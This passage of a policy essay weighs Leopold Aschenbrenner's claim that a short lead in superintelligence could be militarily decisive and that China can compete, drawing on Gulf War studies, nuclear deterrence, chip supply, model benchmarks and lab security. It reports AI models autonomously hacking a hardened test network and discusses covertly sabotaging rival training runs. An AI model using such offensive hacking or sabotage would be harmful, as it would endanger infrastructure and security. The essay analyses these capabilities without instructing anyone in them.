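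The claim about months therefore needs separate support. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country might win with the first superintelligences, before anyone had deployed them widely, by shutting down a rival's forces through hacking, threatening its leaders with small drone swarms, or using new biological weapons. He concedes that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that a country would not need godlike advances to win.

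He also assumes that a superintelligence would fight for the country that built it. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critique published the week after the essay, questions why such a system would care about nationality.

### What won the Gulf War

In Aschenbrenner's account of the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

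These figures are roughly right. The Pentagon's report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), also gives 100 hours for the ground war, and puts tank losses at about 3,800 for Iraq and 15 for the United States in combat. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 coalition dead out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. The total of 292 includes accidents and other deaths that the enemy did not cause. On any of these counts, the coalition's losses were very low. Biddle calculates that its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the one-sided Six-Day War of 1967.

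The essay is less reliable when it says that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in troops, tanks and artillery. Biddle cites a survey for the US Air Force that put Iraqi strength at 200,000 to 220,000 just before the ground invasion. The coalition therefore had nearly four times as many people in the region, though not all were ground troops. The 100-hour ground war also followed more than five weeks of bombing, which had destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks.

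Numbers and bombing still do not explain the result. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argued that the Iraqis had largely lost the will to fight before the bombing began. That seems true of the conscripts on the border, but Biddle shows that the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, did fight. At a map line called 73 Easting, an American force with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a larger Guard brigade in prepared positions. The Iraqis fired back at close range and counterattacked after dark, but they lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed only one.

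Aschenbrenner credits technology such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that could see through dust and darkness. But the technological gap was uneven. Iraq had modern MiG-29 fighters, while most US Marine tank crews attacked in a 1960s model without thermal sights. The Marines nevertheless lost fewer tanks than the Army with its new M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-built T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had.

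Biddle argues that advanced technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than the same mistakes would have been in earlier wars. The Guard piled sand in front of its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand stopped no shells and revealed the tanks' positions to the Americans from thousands of metres away. The Guard's forward posts gave no warning of the attack, and many crews had left their vehicles because they feared air strikes. Biddle tested his explanation by varying the technology and the mistakes in an Army computer simulation of 73 Easting.

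| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | Simulated American vehicle losses |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
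| As in 1991, but attacking in a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

With their full technology, the Americans won with few losses as long as the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes. When the Iraqis made neither, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. With the same equipment, American losses could therefore be light or heavy, depending on how well the defender used the ground.

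This is one simulated battle, and its error-free Iraqis are unrealistic because they perform as well as American troops in every respect. Other analysts also disagreed with Biddle, including Daryl Press, who argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough alone. Press cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin in which, he said, Iraqi shells could not penetrate American tanks even at close range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there had managed between 4 and 11 hits from point-blank range and destroyed four M1s. He added that Press was explaining why the coalition won easily, while he himself was explaining why it lost so few people. Aschenbrenner's argument requires low losses, because he promises the destruction of a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

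If Biddle is right, a lead of 20 or 30 years would matter much less against a competent enemy than it did against Iraq. But his theory could also support Aschenbrenner's argument. A superintelligence could presumably plan an attack, coordinate thousands of vehicles and aim their guns better than any human staff, so the leading country would gain in skill as well as equipment. Its opponents would also be more likely to make mistakes against weapons they had never seen. Biddle allowed that future weapons might change the pattern. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can decide a war, but it is poor evidence that a future lead would do so.

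The war was also limited, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense warned that future aggressors might wonder whether the outcome would have been different if Iraq had acquired them first.

### From designs to weapons

Before an army can fight with a new weapon, someone has to build it, test it and train people or machines to use it. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires these steps to speed up, as well as the research.

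Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think a lead in superintelligence would not decide wars. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They call the contrary view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, technological determinism. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that in some fields the use of AI has lagged decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

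The Pentagon drew a similar lesson from the Gulf War. One of the five general conclusions in its report is that the forces and systems behind the victory take a long time to build. The Pentagon also noted that the coalition had had a long time to move and prepare its troops, which it could not count on in another war.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, though. Regulators make drug companies wait because a bad drug can kill patients, but a government that feared conquest would probably accept much greater risks with an untried weapon. Kapoor and colleagues also think delays can change, and they want to know how to make drug testing faster. A superintelligence could try to shorten the delays for weapons, using better simulations and robotic factories.

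A leader with slow factories could still keep its full technological lead, because it could wait while its AI worked through 30 years of weapon designs and then build only the last. But the production delay would give the rival time to respond. Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence a year before the rival, and each country needs three years to turn designs into a large arsenal. The rival would have superintelligence for the last two years of the leader's buildup, and could look for countermeasures or prepare to strike first. Once its arsenal was built, the leader would have superior forces for about a year, and would have to use them or threaten to use them in that time.

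The industrial explosion Aschenbrenner describes would help a country with a short lead even less. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, enough to produce billions of drones. At 30% a year, an economy grows to nearly 14 times its size in a decade, but only 1.7 times in two years.

The early history of nuclear weapons also gives reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive, although *Situational Awareness* treats them as perhaps the only comparable advantage. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its grip on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American arsenal was small at first and American leaders did not want another war, which shows that a country can have a large technological lead but a much smaller lead in usable power.

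It is also unclear how soon machines could do the kind of military research Aschenbrenner describes. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected, though the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Weapons research involves both kinds of task, since an engineer can check whether a new alloy is stronger but nobody can check in advance how an enemy will respond to a new weapon. This evidence is about the systems of 2026, while Aschenbrenner's argument concerns much better ones.

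### Attacks that need no factory

Hacking avoids most of these delays because an attacker can copy software at once and use it against computers that the victim has already built. This is why Aschenbrenner relies so heavily on hacking in the version of his argument that needs a lead of only months. By the end of 2026, there was also more evidence for this part of his argument than for any other.

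In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended test network until April. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss Aschenbrenner's forecast of superhuman hackers as speculation, as one could have a year earlier.

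The test was still far easier than a wartime attack would be. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Armed forces watch their networks and can disconnect the most important systems or switch to radios and paper. To decide a war, an attacker would also have to disable thousands of different systems at once and keep them disabled, which is much harder than taking over one company's network.

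The second piece of evidence concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The companies told the American government first and withheld the methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

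This looks like the beginning of the kind of advantage Aschenbrenner had in mind. One government learned of a flaw in widely used systems before others did because its companies had the best models. But the two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such a discovery might not stay exclusive for long. The newer standards also already offered a defence. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, so even well-prepared organisations would need months to protect themselves, during which an attacker could learn a great deal. Reading an enemy's messages has helped to win wars, but armies have usually been needed to act on the information.

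### Submarines and mobile missiles

Countries with nuclear weapons avoid attacking one another mainly because each expects that some of the other's weapons would survive a first strike. Submarines hide in the ocean and launchers on trucks keep moving, so an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes ways a superintelligence might remove this protection. Better sensors could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

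*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the possibility seriously but separates two levels of advantage. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) A country with what the paper calls subnuclear dominance could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A country with a strategic monopoly could defeat those deterrents as well. The Gulf War is at most an example of subnuclear dominance, while Aschenbrenner's definition of a decisive advantage requires a strategic monopoly.

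The second is much harder because the attacker has to succeed almost every time. If a country has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one survives about one time in ten, and a single missile submarine can destroy several cities. The chances might not be independent, since one method of disabling command systems could work or fail against everything at once. The attacker could not rehearse that method on the real target without giving it away.

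Iraq's mobile missiles illustrate part of the difficulty. In 1991 the coalition controlled the skies over a mostly open desert, but the Department of Defense still reported that finding and destroying the missiles had been "difficult and costly". Sensors have improved a great deal since then, so the example is weaker evidence of how hard the task will be in the future.

Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence is less encouraging than he suggests. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles, but more than half of those weapons were slow drones. A 99% interception rate would also let through three of 300 missiles, which would be catastrophic if they carried nuclear warheads.

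A threatened country could also respond before the attacker was ready, by building more launchers and decoys or by ordering its forces to fire at the first sign of an attack. Such orders would strengthen deterrence against a surprise strike but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. None of this rules out Aschenbrenner's scenario, since nobody knows what a superintelligence might invent. But it suggests that a leader would need extraordinary confidence in an untested plan, and that dominance over a nuclear rival would come later than dominance on the battlefield, if it came at all.

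### A rival that would not wait

A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. *The AI guys meet national security* says that a prediction of immunity from nuclear attack seems to make a first strike a real possibility. Aschenbrenner also writes in *Situational Awareness* that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", and in a footnote he predicts attempts to disable enemy AI clusters before their owners can turn an advantage in software into missile defences or drone swarms.

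Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that built superintelligence could dominate the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Each power would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to succeed, and would hold back its own because it expected rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers.

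The sabotage could start small and escalate. Spies would first read a lab's messages. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, since insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

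For the same reason, they reject the proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot a huge compound in the desert, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. More fundamentally, the plan assumes that China would do nothing while the United States acquired the means to dictate to it. They expect the usual result to be extreme escalation. They would rather have the powers agree to leave their data centres unfortified, put them far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

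MAIM requires harder judgements from governments than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence could be gradual, and a company might use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and to automate AI research the next. A rival would have to decide in advance which project had gone too far. If it struck too early, it might start a war by attacking a project that was only running a chatbot, and if the intelligence explosion took only months, it might easily strike too late. Hendrycks and colleagues hope AI inspectors could check a data centre without revealing its secrets, but admit the idea is speculative.

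Their preference for covert sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence. They write that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, yet they recommend covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps a saboteur hide. A lab that blames its own software for a failed run will fix the software and try again. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, since bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who trained it.

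The threat to bomb is also hard to believe because MAIM requires a country to attack a nuclear power that has not yet attacked anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. As precedents for such thinking, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb.

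These objections make MAIM an unreliable way to prevent superintelligence, but a rival might still start a war in a failed attempt to stop an American project. Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. But if China believed that a lead in superintelligence decides wars, it would have the most reason to strike at that point, and it would have to trust a promise it would soon be unable to enforce.

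## Whether China is racing and could catch up

Aschenbrenner fears both a Chinese superintelligence and a desperate Chinese attack on an American one, so his argument depends heavily on his fourth premise, that China can compete. He defends it with three claims without separating them. He says China has the industrial means, will commit to the race once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, and can steal what it fails to invent. Any of these could be true without the others. Chinese companies could come close to the American frontier without theft or an order from Beijing, and much of what happened after 2024 looks roughly like that, though American companies dispute that there was no theft.

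### Chips and electricity

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects China to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and the most advanced machines for printing circuits out of Chinese factories, which leaves those factories at the 7-nanometre process, some way behind Taiwan. Aschenbrenner argues that 7 nanometres is enough, because Nvidia's A100 used it and most of the gains in AI chips have come from better design.

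He compares Huawei's Ascend 910B, which cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100, with Nvidia's H100, which was about three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000. A dollar spent on Nvidia therefore bought 2 to 2.6 times as much computing power, which he rounds to two to three times. He adds that more expensive chips would raise the cost of a data centre by much less. Fabrication, memory and packaging account for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling China's manufacturing costs would add at most about a quarter to the total. He thinks China could bear even a tenfold increase without hugely raising the total, but by the same calculation the total could double.

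The price of a chip is a poor guide to how many a country can make. Aschenbrenner called the quantity a critical open question, and it turned out to be the weak point of his argument. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, between 1% and 2% of the 12 to 16 million that manufacturers worldwide were expected to ship. Other analysts gave figures several times higher than Kessler's. By one industry estimate, Huawei had also obtained enough silicon for about 2.9 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, before that route closed. Some of the 910Bs that Aschenbrenner priced may therefore have reflected Taiwan's manufacturing ability rather than China's.

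The resulting gap in computing power is large. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) puts one leading American lab's capacity at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times that of DeepSeek, China's best-known lab. A factor of 36 is about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about three years of growth at Aschenbrenner's trend rate for training compute.

Aschenbrenner's argument about electricity was stronger. He wrote that China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American capacity had stayed roughly flat. China has since built faster. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* reports that it has added 1,100 gigawatts since 2022, including 420 in 2025 alone. The total is nearly the capacity of the whole American grid. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their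 rated capacity. If the plants added in 2025 averaged a fifth of their capacity, they would supply an average of 84 gigawatts, close to the 100 that Aschenbrenner thought a trillion-dollar training cluster would need. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China has always kept at least twice the capacity it needs, and that it regards data centres as a convenient way to use the surplus.

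Even so, Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in America as of May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. A UBS analyst quoted in *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips* expects China to build another 25 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029, after only 5 in the previous two years, but says this depends on China making many more high-end chips. Aschenbrenner thought a single 100-gigawatt cluster would be much easier for China to build than for the United States. He expected power to be the main limit on the largest clusters, which fits American experience fairly well, but in China the limit has been chips.

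That limit depends partly on US policy. Aschenbrenner praised the export controls and wanted the government to go further. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the Trump administration instead scrapped a rule restricting the worldwide spread of AI chips in May 2025, and that in December it announced Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. If China gets enough chips, from Nvidia or Huawei, its spare electricity will start to matter a great deal.

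### DeepSeek's reasoning model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company trained it with the reward method described earlier and published both the method and the weights. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares.

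Aschenbrenner argued that American labs were inventing a way past the data wall, probably through reinforcement learning, and that China would be stuck without it. He expected the labs to leak such breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. China got the breakthrough sooner than he feared, but there is no public evidence that it stole it. Knowing that OpenAI had succeeded probably helped competitors a lot, because they could see which approach was worth their limited computing power. Lab security can't keep that knowledge secret once a product is on sale.

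DeepSeek also needed surprisingly little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth as many as GPT-4. Grok 3, which xAI released a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as many as R1 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's combined index of capabilities, though the difference is within the margin of error. Aschenbrenner had predicted that secret American algorithms would be worth as much as a cluster 10 or 100 times bigger, but in this case the Chinese company was more efficient.

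DeepSeek's R1 was between one and four months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, depending on how the gap is measured. R1 scored 139.3, while OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September and its full o1 model 142.7 in mid-December. The lag was four months counting from o1-mini, which R1 had beaten, and one month counting from o1, which it had not yet matched. A straight line between the two gives about three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these as the usual ways to measure a gap when labs release models only every few months, but prefers smooth trend lines. Headlines about China's lag often differ only because they use different methods.

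Chinese models were also unusually close to American ones when R1 was released. Epoch found that they trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### The gap in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the most careful test of a Chinese model in 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. An American agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one test to check that it was running the model properly.

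| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing known software bugs (SWE-Bench) | 81% | 74% |
| Visual puzzles, partly secret (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages, secret (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

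DeepSeek is close to GPT-5.5 on older public tests, partly because both are near the maximum score, but it is far behind on newer or secret ones. CAISI combines the results on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds that a model will solve a given task. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

This also helps to explain why some sources report near-parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. A 3% gap in scores can correspond to almost any number of months, and it would mean much more on a hard test than on an easy one.

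Expectations rose and fell during the year. On 20 July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought that the new model, from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap within "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

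Huxiu reports that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with a score of 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because a newer version of the index gives more weight to secret questions and long autonomous tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. But much of the widening was real. In just over a month that autumn, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while one of OpenAI's cheaper models scored 57 at $1.01.

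The lag is smaller in hacking, which Aschenbrenner's scenario of a quick victory depends on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that models with published weights trailed the best closed models in hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in July 2026. AISI thinks the lag has broadly held since. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network, which two OpenAI models had completed by the start of December.

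Judging by these measurements, China was between four and nine months behind in 2026, and its position worsened in the autumn. The nine-month figure comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Even nine months is well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner considered a healthy lead. But the same number of months represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If American labs are improving their models at twice their old pace, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, an eight-month lead equals about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

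### Locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an American lead would not last, because Chinese spies could take whatever they wanted. His evidence, in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is mostly about weak security at the labs. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Researchers talked at parties, and passers-by could look through office windows. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 might stop North Korea and level 4 would give a lab some chance against the most capable states.

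He wanted the labs to protect algorithmic secrets immediately and to secure model weights by the time AGI arrived. The first steps would be ordinary. Quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought only dozens of people at each lab needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them and keep the details from everyone else.

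Protection against a determined state would be far more disruptive. Labs would have to disconnect their data centres from outside networks and guard them like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work under constant monitoring in sealed rooms built for classified intelligence, with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Engineers would have to check the entire supply chain for tampered hardware, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. He concludes that only a government project could make the risk small, which is one of his main arguments for The Project.

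He accepts that this would slow research, but argues that a country is better off keeping its secrets and working at 90% speed than working at full speed and losing them. That is persuasive if research slows by only 10%. But he also says that clusters that run models for users need the same protection as those that train them, because both store the weights. A cluster disconnected from outside networks can't serve customers, whose payments fund the next cluster. The companies could keep their best models for internal use and sell weaker ones, but they would lose a lot of revenue and would probably resist.

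Algorithmic secrets, which he considers more urgent to protect, may also be harder to protect than model weights. A RAND report on AI security notes that a lab can keep weights in one place, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) concludes that protecting even the weights from foreign states would take a level of security never seen before.

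### Theft and copying

The best-documented case of AI secrets being stolen for China, which Aschenbrenner cites, is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files he took mainly concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its large clusters. They would help someone build a data centre, but they are not the recipe for a frontier model that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

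Stronger claims about espionage rest on assumption. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who supposes that China downloads all American AI research every night. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that cites Aschenbrenner's essay, says that other foreign powers have probably penetrated the labs too. Successful spying leaves no public record, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can rule this out. China's persistent lag behind American labs is some evidence against the most extreme of these claims. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and China to match them if they did not. The actual lag, well under a year, is between the two. But it doesn't show that the secrets are safe, because a country short of chips would find it hard to use everything it stole.

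American companies complain more often about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train the underlying model contained material written by AI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation breaks the companies' terms of service, but it is less clear whether it counts as theft, particularly since the American labs trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

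It is hard to say how much distillation has helped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning employees. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and American companies could act against it. Both Huxiu and Ahmed list the American crackdown on distillation among the Chinese labs' current difficulties. If the crackdown caused some of the widening of the gap in late 2026, distillation had been important. But the gap may also have widened because American companies released new models unusually quickly that autumn and had far more chips.

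Distillation weakens Aschenbrenner's security plan because even if a lab guards its weights perfectly, competitors can train their models on the answers it sells. But distillation is a poor way to overtake a rival. A company that learns from released models will tend to stay behind the models its rivals have not released, and its progress will depend partly on theirs. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the important question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down, which the current lag does not show.

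### Data centres in the Gulf

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner also warned American companies against accepting money and electricity from Middle Eastern autocracies to build data centres there. Anyone with physical access to a data centre can steal model weights more easily, and might pass them to China. A host government could also seize the chips at a critical moment, or gain influence just from being able to do so. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s, and likened building AGI data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

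In November 2025, Dubach reports, the American government instead authorised the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300s to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and its partners were also building a site, Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts planned for the third quarter of 2026 and an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts. Supporters of such deals argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that it is better for them to depend on American chips than on Huawei's.

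Aschenbrenner was right that the Gulf would gain a role in AI development, but the danger he described is still mostly in the future. He expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to use about a gigawatt, five times as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE. A 5-gigawatt site would be half the size he projected for the largest cluster of 2028, and easily big enough to hold weights worth stealing. The supporters' argument about Huawei is reasonable for ordinary business uses of AI, but much weaker for a system that could automate AI research, because a single theft could erase the American lead.

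### What Beijing wants

The claim that China will race to build AGI rests on a forecast about its leaders. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought they had probably not yet grasped what AGI meant, and he did not claim they were racing. He expected them to grasp it as AI began to automate software engineering, revenue soared and companies built trillion-dollar clusters. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was competing seriously a year and a half after it made AI a priority. Others soon stated his forecast as fact, including a congressional commission that offered no evidence for it.

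Sceptics who doubt that China is racing to AGI point to the government's published plans. The national AI plan of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its targets for the size of the industry look like ordinary industrial growth. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, saw a party document of July 2024 as the clearest sign so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

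These plans are better evidence of what Beijing has told officials to do than of what its leaders privately believe. The 2017 plan predates ChatGPT by five years, and a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it. But a programme on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be difficult to hide for long, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a large share of China's best researchers.

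Those who think China is racing to AGI can cite Chinese executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translate this as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", which might mean little more than systems like ChatGPT.

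The Chinese state is also putting money into AI. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, AleksandarK presents a one-trillion-yuan plan for the AI industry, worth about $138 billion, as China's answer to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre venture. However, the plan consists of finance that the state-owned Bank of China offered to companies throughout the AI supply chain over five years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend more than twice as much in 2025 alone. More recently, Li Qiang, the prime minister, mentioned giant data centres for the first time in his annual address and promised projects to coordinate computing with electricity supply. This could be the start of the awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted, or normal Chinese industrial policy, which also produced the solar panels and the power grid.

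The two sides are partly answering different questions. Several Chinese companies clearly want to build AGI, and the state helps them with finance, electricity and domestic chips. But there is little evidence that the state itself has made reaching AGI before the United States a national goal. The distinction matters because a company that wants AGI will respond to prices, chip supplies and regulation, while a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept almost any sacrifice. By late 2026, several of Aschenbrenner's triggers had at least begun to appear, including the surge in revenue and the automation of much software work, but no Chinese crash programme was visible.

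Beijing could still decide to race to AGI. Its current policy is producing power stations, a growing chip industry and many competent AI companies, all of which a later AGI project could use. American behaviour may affect the decision, since Chinese leaders who read that Washington intends to win a decisive military advantage have an obvious reason to want one too.

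## Whether winning a race would make superintelligence safer

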